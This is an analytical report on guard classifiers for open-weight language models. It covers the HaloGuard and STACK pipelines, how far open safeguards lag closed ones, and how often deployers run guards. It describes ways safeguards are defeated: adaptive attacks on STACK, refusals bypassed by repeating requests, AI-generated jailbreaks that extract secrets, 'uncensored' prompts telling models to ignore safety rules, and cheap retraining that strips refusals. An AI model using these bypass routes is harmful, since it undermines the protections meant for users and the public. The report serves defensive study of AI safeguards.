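*HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average F1 of 90.9% on seven public benchmarks for the smaller version of the model, which has 0.8 billion parameters. This is the highest average in Astroware's comparison, which includes open guards of up to 27 billion parameters. The model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. But Astroware ran the comparison itself and modelled the style of its synthetic prompts partly on the training portions of public benchmarks, so HaloGuard may do better on those benchmarks than on a deployer's own traffic.

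HaloGuard also reproduces only half of Anthropic's 2025 system, because it checks prompts but not answers. Astroware plans to add answer checking and streaming later. The 17-month delay applies to generating data from a detailed written constitution, not to synthetic data in general. Google trained ShieldGemma mainly on synthetic examples in 2024, before Anthropic published its method.

### An open pipeline modelled on Anthropic's

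An academic team assembled a complete open system much sooner. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), a paper from FAR.AI and the UK's AISI, describes a pipeline inspired by Constitutional Classifiers. The first version of the paper appeared in June 2025, about five months after Anthropic's, and the code is public.

The pipeline puts an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The user receives Qwen3-14B's answer only if both classifiers' scores are below their thresholds.

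*STACK* tested six classifiers in this arrangement. Four were purpose-built guards: WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma. The other two were general-purpose chat models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, with no extra training. *STACK* gave these two a prompt with a few worked examples that asked whether a text was harmful. It then calculated the score from how much more likely the model was to answer "yes" than "no", as Shieldstral does.

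The team then ran three published automated attacks against each version. The questions came from StrongREJECT, which covers many kinds of harm, and ClearHarm, which contains only requests with no plausible innocent use. An attack on a question counted as successful if any of its attempts produced an answer with the highest possible harm rating.

The prompted Gemma 2 did best overall. No attack succeeded against Gemma 2 on ClearHarm, and it beat ShieldGemma on both sets, though ShieldGemma was the purpose-built guard that held up best against the most effective attack. Surprisingly, Google made ShieldGemma from the same Gemma 2 model, so the additional safety training seems to have made it worse at this task, possibly because it was trained on only four broad kinds of harm, while a chat model can use everything it learned in training about a dangerous subject.

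The test favoured the defence because McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that every version refused 15% of a set of harmless queries, a rate they acknowledge most products could not tolerate. Anthropic set its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A stricter limit in the test might have changed the ranking as well as the success rates.

The comparison may also have been unfair to some of the purpose-built guards. The team gave the output classifier only the answer and left the user's prompt blank for guards that expected it, so Llama Guard could not judge an answer in context. The output classifiers also ran only once the answer was complete, so the pipeline lacked the streaming check in Anthropic's original.

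Adaptive testing by the same team later defeated the pipeline.

The result still matters for the question of delay, because Gemma 2 came out in 2024 and anyone could have built this pipeline before Anthropic described its own. The delay came from the time it took to find out that a careful prompt could beat several guards trained for the job.

Some delays may also be deliberate. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their classifiers or similar ones, because attackers can practise on the released copy. A company that follows this advice will publish a method late or not at all, even if an open version would help deployers.

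### Data, staff and operations

Some of what makes a closed safeguard work isn't in the weights of any model, so a deployer cannot download it.

The rules for specialist classifiers are partly public. A deployer could adapt Sharma and colleagues' example constitutions on chemical weapons into a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard. Good examples are harder to get, because experts have to judge whether an answer about a pathogen or a software flaw would really help an attacker, and publishing the dangerous examples would give attackers the information the classifier is meant to block.

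OpenAI added no biological or cyber data to gpt-oss-safeguard. HaloGuard's constitution covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking, but its seven benchmarks test mostly general harms, so they can't show whether it would recognise the kind of disguised threat that other open guards missed.

Calibration needs a lot of traffic. A deployer can set a first threshold on WildChat, as Anthropic does, but the deployer's own users may behave differently. Anthropic's first estimate of additional refusals, 0.38 percentage points, came from 5,000 real conversations, so it represents 19 more refusals. At the newer system's rate of 0.05%, the same sample would contain two or three flags. To measure such a rate to within about 20% of its true value, a deployer would need roughly 100 flags, or 200,000 exchanges. A service with 1,000 exchanges a day would take more than six months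 to collect them.

Money is the main obstacle to red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours attacking the final version of Anthropic's system, or about 43 working weeks for one person. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, helped organise the work. Few deployers could pay for this alone, but those using the same guard could share the cost, and everyone who installed the resulting update would benefit. Astroware says it attacks HaloGuard continuously to find new training examples, which gives its users some of this benefit without independent testers.

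Account histories offer less protection once a model's weights are public. AISI's July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. A deployer controls access to its own service and can write software to track suspicious accounts there. But a user it bans can go to another company that serves the same model, or download the model and run it privately. A user banned by OpenAI at least has to open a new account or settle for a different model.

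Rapid response depends on someone noticing a new attack. OpenAI can look for one in its own traffic, but the developer of an open guard normally receives no traffic from the people who run it. AISI considers this privacy a benefit of open models, but it also means the developer learns about an attack only if a deployer reports it.

A classifier that reads a written policy is quicker to update, but someone still has to work out what to write and check that the change doesn't block harmless requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open releases who argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital cannot. Many deployers are in the same position as the hospital. They installed a model to do some other job and have no security team on call.

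### The delays compared with the capability lag

If open-weight models trailed closed ones by several years, deployers would have plenty of time to build safeguards. The current estimates are much shorter.

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Cyber tasks, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
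| Cyber tasks, models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months, so open models have not been catching up steadily on this measure.

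AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The models' safeguards rarely interfered with the tests.

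AISI warns that its results don't predict when open models will match the large jump in hacking ability it found in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the slightly longer cyber lag in the table, for the newer GLM-5.3.

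Three parts of the safeguard in the first table date from 2025 and have an open version. The open policy-reading classifier followed its closed counterpart sooner than open models matched closed ones on any of these capability measures. An open version of classification during generation took eight months, which is within AISI's range for cyber ability that year. Open constitution-based training data took 17 months, at least seven months longer than the top of that range. During those extra months, a deployer could run a model with roughly the hacking ability of January 2025's best closed models but could not download a guard trained by Anthropic's method.

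However, the capability lag ends when an open model performs as well as a closed one, while the delays in the first table end when someone releases the first open version, however good it is. Qwen3Guard-Stream ended the delay for streaming classifiers in September 2025, but there is no evidence that it resists attacks as well as Anthropic's classifier did in January. The lag in performance could therefore be much longer than the delay in the table.

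### One number for the safeguard lag

A single figure would be easier to use than a list of ten parts with different dates. A company deciding whether to release a capable model's weights, or a government deciding whether to object, needs to know whether deployers will be able to protect the model in time. AISI gives a similar reason for measuring the cyber gap, which is that defenders then know roughly how long they have to prepare. Epoch's index shows that researchers can reduce many different abilities to one scale.

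Testers could measure how far open classifiers lag behind closed ones. They would set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of the same ordinary conversations, measure how many of a private set of attacks each one caught, and repeat the test every few months. The lag would be the time between a closed classifier catching a given share of the attacks and an open one doing so.

Even then, the measured lag could mislead. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of the capability gap, uses this method for ordinary benchmarks and finds, for example, that DeepSeek's open R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months. It notes that the first model to reach a threshold has often had a lucky result. If testers try more closed models than open ones, there are more chances for a lucky closed result, which makes the lag look longer than it is. It is also unclear whether 4.3 months describes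 the gap when the closed model appeared or when the open model caught up.

A single figure is even less useful for the safeguard as a whole. The four parts with a date in both columns have delays of −25, 8, 3 and 17 months. Their average is less than one month, which describes none of them and gives the false impression that open safeguards have almost caught up. The average also leaves out calibration, red-teaming, account histories and rapid response, which have no release date to count from, and a deployer will not get a response team by waiting another year.

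A single number can therefore summarize how well classifiers perform on a common test, but not everything a frontier developer does around them. The closest thing to a common test is OpenAI's internal one, and no open model in OpenAI's October 2025 results matched Safety Reasoner on it. Because the test is private, only OpenAI can find out when one does.

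## Whether deployers of open models run guard models

There appears to be no published figure for the share of deployers who run a guard model. Claims that guards are widely or rarely used usually rest on indirect evidence. People may download a guard without installing it, ignore one that their hosting company offers, or make less strict one that a service turns on by default. A guard protects people only when it checks live traffic, which outsiders can rarely observe.

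### What download counts measure

Hugging Face, where most developers publish open-weight models, displays a monthly download count for each model. The page for Meta's Llama Guard 4 has shown a count of 154,991. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of more than 3 million a month for gpt-oss-120b, about 20 times as many. Neither figure counts deployers, and the two may come from different months, so the ratio doesn't show what share of deployers add a guard.

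Hugging Face's download figures count requests for a model's files, not the number of people making them. An automated software test that fetches the model every hour adds about 720 downloads a month, so 215 such tests could produce Llama Guard 4's entire total. A company that downloads the guard once and checks every message with it for a year adds one download.

The download count also misses some users. At least one other account has uploaded its own copy of Meta's guard, and downloads of that copy don't add to the original's total. People who use the guard through a hosting company aren't counted either, because they don't download it.

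Hugging Face links Llama Guard 4 to 100 "Spaces", small applications that people publish on the site. The first few listed include a hackathon entry, a translation tool and a benchmark for guard models. Developers are trying the guard out, but this list can't show whether any large product depends on it.

### Guards released alongside open-weight models

A deployer is presumably more likely to install a guard model if the main model's developer supplies one. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten popular open-weight model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. They focused on safeguards that users cannot easily remove, so they left guard models out of the main comparison. But they note that several of the organisations had released guard models, including Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard.

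The table extends this to the developers of some leading models from 2026. "Not established" means the developer has no confirmed guard, though one may exist.

| Developer | Open-weight models | Guard from the same developer |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Qwen3Guard |
| Google | Gemma | ShieldGemma |
| IBM | Granite | Granite Guardian |
| Meta | Llama, Muse Glimmer | Llama Guard 4, designed for Llama 4; none established for Muse Glimmer |
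| Mistral AI | Mistral, Ministral | Shieldstral |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron | Nemotron guard models |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | gpt-oss-safeguard |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | not established |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | not established |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | not established |
| Z.ai | GLM | not established |

Even when a guard model is available, deployers have to decide whether to use it. Someone who wants to add a guard to a Qwen model has to download Qwen3Guard separately, run it as a second program and write the code that connects the two.

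Some very capable models come from developers without an established guard. GLM-5.2, for example, was the best open-weight model at hacking that AISI had tested by July 2026. Its deployers could still use another company's guard, because a classifier that reads ordinary text works with any main model, but they would have to choose and test one without the developer's advice.

### What hosting services offer and what they impose

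Many deployers pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model for them, and several of these companies also host a guard model. DeepInfra sells access to Meta's Llama Guard 4 for $0.18 per million tokens, and OpenRouter lists it at the same price. NVIDIA's catalogue of hosted models also includes it. The French company OVHcloud offers two sizes of Qwen3Guard, free during a trial period, according to its *Safety first*.

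On all of these services, the guard is a separate product that runs only if the customer's software sends it text. The software also has to read the verdict and decide whether to pass the prompt to the main model.

The instructions that come with a guard can also weaken it. OVHcloud recommends submitting each part of a conversation separately, because guard models tend to do better on short texts. A guard used this way can't judge an answer together with its prompt, so it may miss a recipe disguised as a riddle.

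Microsoft's Azure applies its own content filter to the models it hosts, and customers can adjust it. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to people seeking help, used Azure to run DeepSeek-V3.2 and three closed models. The study set the filter to its minimum to observe the models' own behaviour. A commercial customer might do the same to avoid false alarms, but how many do is unknown outside Microsoft.

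Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) provides some evidence on the developers' own services. Ubicloud, a cloud company, paid the firm Superagent to carry out the study. It proposes purpose-built guards as a next step, so both companies may have a commercial interest in the result.

Superagent sent about 2,600 test prompts, including 660 harmful requests or jailbreaks, to each of the DeepSeek and Kimi models through their developers' own services. Moonshot AI's service blocked three prompts before they reached Kimi, and the study mentions no such blocks for DeepSeek. Moonshot therefore seems to run an input filter that stops very little of what a general-purpose guard would flag. The test could have missed a filter that checks only the models' answers.

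AISI also met little resistance when it gave hacking tasks to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, mainly when asked to reverse-engineer compiled programs, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times. AISI didn't use the developers' own services. It may have run the models itself, but if it used commercial hosts, they apparently didn't block requests for help with cyberattacks.

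### Scans of public servers

Researchers can also look for self-hosted open models that are reachable from the internet. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 320,102 public services built with 15 programs. Many of the services were insecurely configured.

The most detailed scans cover Ollama, a popular program for running language models at home or on a rented server. A normal installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. But the standard set-up for Docker, a tool for packaging software, can open Ollama to the internet, and Ollama doesn't require a password. Anyone who finds such a server can use its models for free.

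In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet every day for a year and found Ollama servers at 152,137 addresses. They asked each server for a list of its installed models, and none of the ten most common was a guard model.

The published counts also imply that no single guard model was installed on more than about 6% of the servers on an average day. The tenth most common model appeared in 306,757 of about 4.8 million daily observations of servers, or about 6%. The share for any one guard could be far lower. Several guards together could exceed 6%, because Xu and colleagues counted each version of each model separately.

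A server's list of installed models does not reliably show whether its owner uses a guard. The owner may run one on another machine or inside a chat application, where the scan would not find it, or may install one and never use it. The sample also leaves out servers behind a login page or firewall, whose owners have taken at least one precaution and are probably more likely to run a guard.

To find out whether a guard is active, researchers would have to send harmful prompts to strangers' servers and examine the responses. Xu and colleagues sent no prompts, to limit their effect on the people they were studying. Even with responses, researchers would often struggle to tell a guard's block from the main model's refusal. These obstacles help explain why nobody has published a figure for how often guards are used in live deployments.

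The same scan suggests that many owners do little maintenance. Xu and colleagues found servers running versions of Ollama without the fixes for five known security flaws. For each flaw, fewer than 3% of the affected servers had upgraded at the same address by the end of the study. Owners who leave a published flaw unfixed for months seem unlikely to test a guard, tune its threshold and replace it when a better one comes out.

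Fewer owners seem to have removed safeguards on purpose. The security research group SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 Ollama servers over 293 days. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, at least 201 of them used a standard "uncensored" prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety rules. That is about 0.1%, but the scan could detect only prompts that the servers revealed, and it could not detect models retrained to stop refusing.

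If most owners accept the default settings, changing those settings could do more than persuading owners one at a time. Xu and colleagues make this argument about passwords and network access, and note that Amazon's cloud service and its competitor DigitalOcean both offer a one-click installation of Ollama with a chat interface. Such a package could include a small guard, switched on by default. There is no sign that either company has done this, and an owner could still turn the guard off.

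### Live traffic and surveys

The closest evidence of guard models in use comes from OpenRouter, which publishes how many tokens individual applications send to each model. The application that used Meta's Llama Guard 4 the most sent it 226 million tokens, and the second sent 140 million, over a period OpenRouter doesn't state. If an average check took 1,000 tokens, the top application would have made about 226,000 checks.

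At least a few applications therefore use the guard heavily. They may be checking live conversations, but researchers labeling a large dataset would produce the same kind of traffic. The figures also can't be used to calculate an adoption rate, because an application that reaches its main model through OpenRouter may run its guard elsewhere.

No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of deployers specifically about guard models. Companies that sell AI security products often survey their market, but their results are weak evidence because their customers and contacts are unlikely to be typical. The word "guardrails" can also mean a list of banned words, an instruction to the main model or a rule about which employees may use the model, so a company could truthfully report that it has guardrails without running a classifier.

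A useful survey would cover which guard the deployer runs, whether it checks prompts, answers or both, and what happens when it flags something. It would also have to include hobbyists and small companies, who are hard to reach and may make up a large share of deployers.

### Cost, delay and hardware

A hosted guard is cheap for an ordinary chatbot. If checking one exchange takes 2,000 tokens, checking a million costs $360 at the usual price for Llama Guard 4.

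The price matters more for agents, which process far more text. AISI estimates that a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Sending all those tokens through Llama Guard 4 would cost $18, which would add about 40% to the GLM-5.2 bill and is 15 times the DeepSeek bill. In practice, a guard would need to check far fewer tokens, because an agent's software resends much of the same text to the main model at every step. But main models are now cheap enough that a carelessly designed check could cost more than running the model it protects.

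Delay is a more common concern. OpenRouter reports a typical response time of 0.22 seconds for Llama Guard 4 at its fastest host. At that speed, checking both the prompt and the answer would add nearly half a second, on top of the wait for a complete answer. A deployer can hide the delay from the prompt check by starting the main model at the same time, though this wastes some computing when the guard blocks the prompt.

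People who run models on their own computers also need enough memory for the guard model. Most of the models in SentinelLABS's scan were in compressed formats, usually with four bits per parameter, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model in this format needs about 4 gigabytes of memory for its parameters. Llama Guard 4 needs about 24 gigabytes in the format Meta publishes, so it would take about six times as much memory as the model it guards.

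Much smaller guards exist, however. The smallest Qwen3Guard needs little more than 1 gigabyte uncompressed. In OVHcloud's own tests, it missed 20% of attacks, the same as the version with 8 billion parameters, and flagged 6% of harmless texts, compared with 4% for the larger version. OVHcloud gives few details of the tests, so the two may differ more on other data. Still, limited hardware is a better reason to avoid Llama Guard 4 than to avoid guards altogether.

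Missing software support can also be an obstacle. The mozilla.ai wrapper does not support Llama Guard 4, so a developer who relies on the wrapper has to use an older version of Llama Guard or write their own code to connect Llama Guard 4.

### False alarms and trust in the model's refusals

Deployers can see the harm a guard model does more easily than the good. A customer whose harmless question is blocked may complain or leave, but someone who gets instructions for a crime has no reason to tell the deployer. In Meta's own tests in English, Llama Guard 4 flagged 11% of harmless answers and missed 31% of harmful ones, which gives a cautious deployer reason to hesitate before using it.

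Many deployers may also believe that the main model's refusals are enough, and some test results support that belief. In Superagent's study, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored about 98 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests, level with Claude Opus 4.8, though DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 84.

The results changed when Superagent used another AI model to invent attacks and revise them after each failure. The table shows how many of these attacks Superagent confirmed as successful. The attacks included attempts to extract secrets and plant false information, as well as requests for harmful content.

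| Main model | Successful attacks | Attacks tried |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27 | 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 31 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 | 63 |

Ubicloud's study suggests, as an interpretation, that the classifiers around Claude explain most of the gap. Superagent never tested the open models with a guard, or Claude without its safeguards, so the gap could equally come from better training. The attacking model also chose different attacks for each target. Some attacks counted as successful because the model's written reasoning contained harmful text, even though its final answer was a refusal. A deployer who hides that reasoning from users would be less exposed than the table suggests.

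The study is therefore poor evidence that a guard would close the gap, but better evidence that a high score on a public list of harmful prompts doesn't mean a model refuses reliably. On SecureBio's biology benchmark, every open-weight model tested answered more than half of the dangerous questions, which is an independent reason to doubt their refusals.

A guard's value also depends on the product. A company that uses an open model to sort its own invoices, with no outside users, has little reason to check for questions about making bombs. It may have more reason to check incoming documents for hidden instructions, particularly if the model can send emails or make payments. A public chatbot for teenagers needs much broader protection. If a survey found that few deployers run guards, many of those without one would have sensibly decided that they did not need it.

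### Liability and the EU AI Act

Fear of lawsuits may give deployers a stronger incentive to run guard models than fear of misuse does, because the developers of open models pass much of the legal risk to their users. Meta's licence for Llama 4, which also covers Llama Guard 4, offers the model without warranty and makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether it is suitable. Users must also indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of it, so a deployer cannot expect Meta to pay for the consequences if the guard misses something.

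Running a guard could still help a deployer show that it took reasonable care. It could also create evidence against the deployer, for example if the guard flagged a conversation and nobody acted on it. How much weight a court would give either is uncertain.

The EU AI Act does not specifically require anyone to run a guard model. It uses "deployer" in a narrower sense, for a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and excludes personal, non-professional use. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model and sells it under its own name is generally that system's "provider", which has different duties.

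Most of the Act's duties for deployers concern high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Once those rules take effect, deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor how the system performs. If those instructions include running a guard model, a deployer that doesn't run one could breach the duty to follow them. For an ordinary customer-service chatbot, the main requirement is to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system.

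The Act also has rules on "systemic risk", which cover dangers closer to those that frontier developers' strictest safeguards address. They require developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open ones, to assess and reduce such risks. A developer could release a guard to help meet this requirement, but it has no practical way to make everyone who downloads the model use it. The legal pressure to run a guard is therefore weakest for private users, who are outside the Act's definition of a deployer and can run the model without one.

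### What a guard cannot prevent

A guard model protects against misuse by a deployer's users only while the deployer keeps it on. Someone who runs the model privately is both deployer and user, so they can leave the guard out. AISI states that monitoring, classifiers and bans "cannot be universally applied once weights are made public". Casper and colleagues, who include AISI researchers, consider filters valuable to release with open models but say they are "trivial" for users to disable.

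Disabling a guard model takes no technical skill, because a deployer can simply not install it. Removing the main model's own refusals takes slightly more effort. Casper and colleagues estimate that altering even a model that withstands thousands of steps of further training might take only minutes and tens of dollars. They also report that thousands of open text models already exist in versions retrained to drop their safeguards, so most people wouldn't have to do the work themselves.

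According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The people who make it choose these tools for their lack of safeguards, so better guards on commercial services would not affect them.

Supporters of wider adoption can reply that much misuse passes through hosted services, where guards are effective. SentinelLABS notes that frontier developers have reported criminal groups and state-backed hackers using their platforms for spam, phishing, disinformation and network attacks. These groups could have run open models privately, but they used closed services that monitor their customers. Evidently, convenience and quality mattered more to them than secrecy, at least some of the time.

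The size of the best open models also supports this reply. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters and would need about 275 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter. Few people have a machine with that much memory at home, so most users of the largest open models depend on a host. If the main hosts ran guards by default, they could stop many opportunistic users who don't know how to rent and configure a server or wouldn't bother to.

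This argument has a gap, because the reports of misuse come from closed services. Nobody has published the share of open-model misuse that passes through hosts. Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they have no record of an attacker who runs a model privately.

Attackers can also avoid monitored services without owning the hardware. They can rent graphics processors by the hour and install the model themselves. For smaller models, they can use one of the exposed Ollama servers, whose owner pays for the electricity and probably isn't checking the prompts. A user blocked by one host can also try another that doesn't run a guard.
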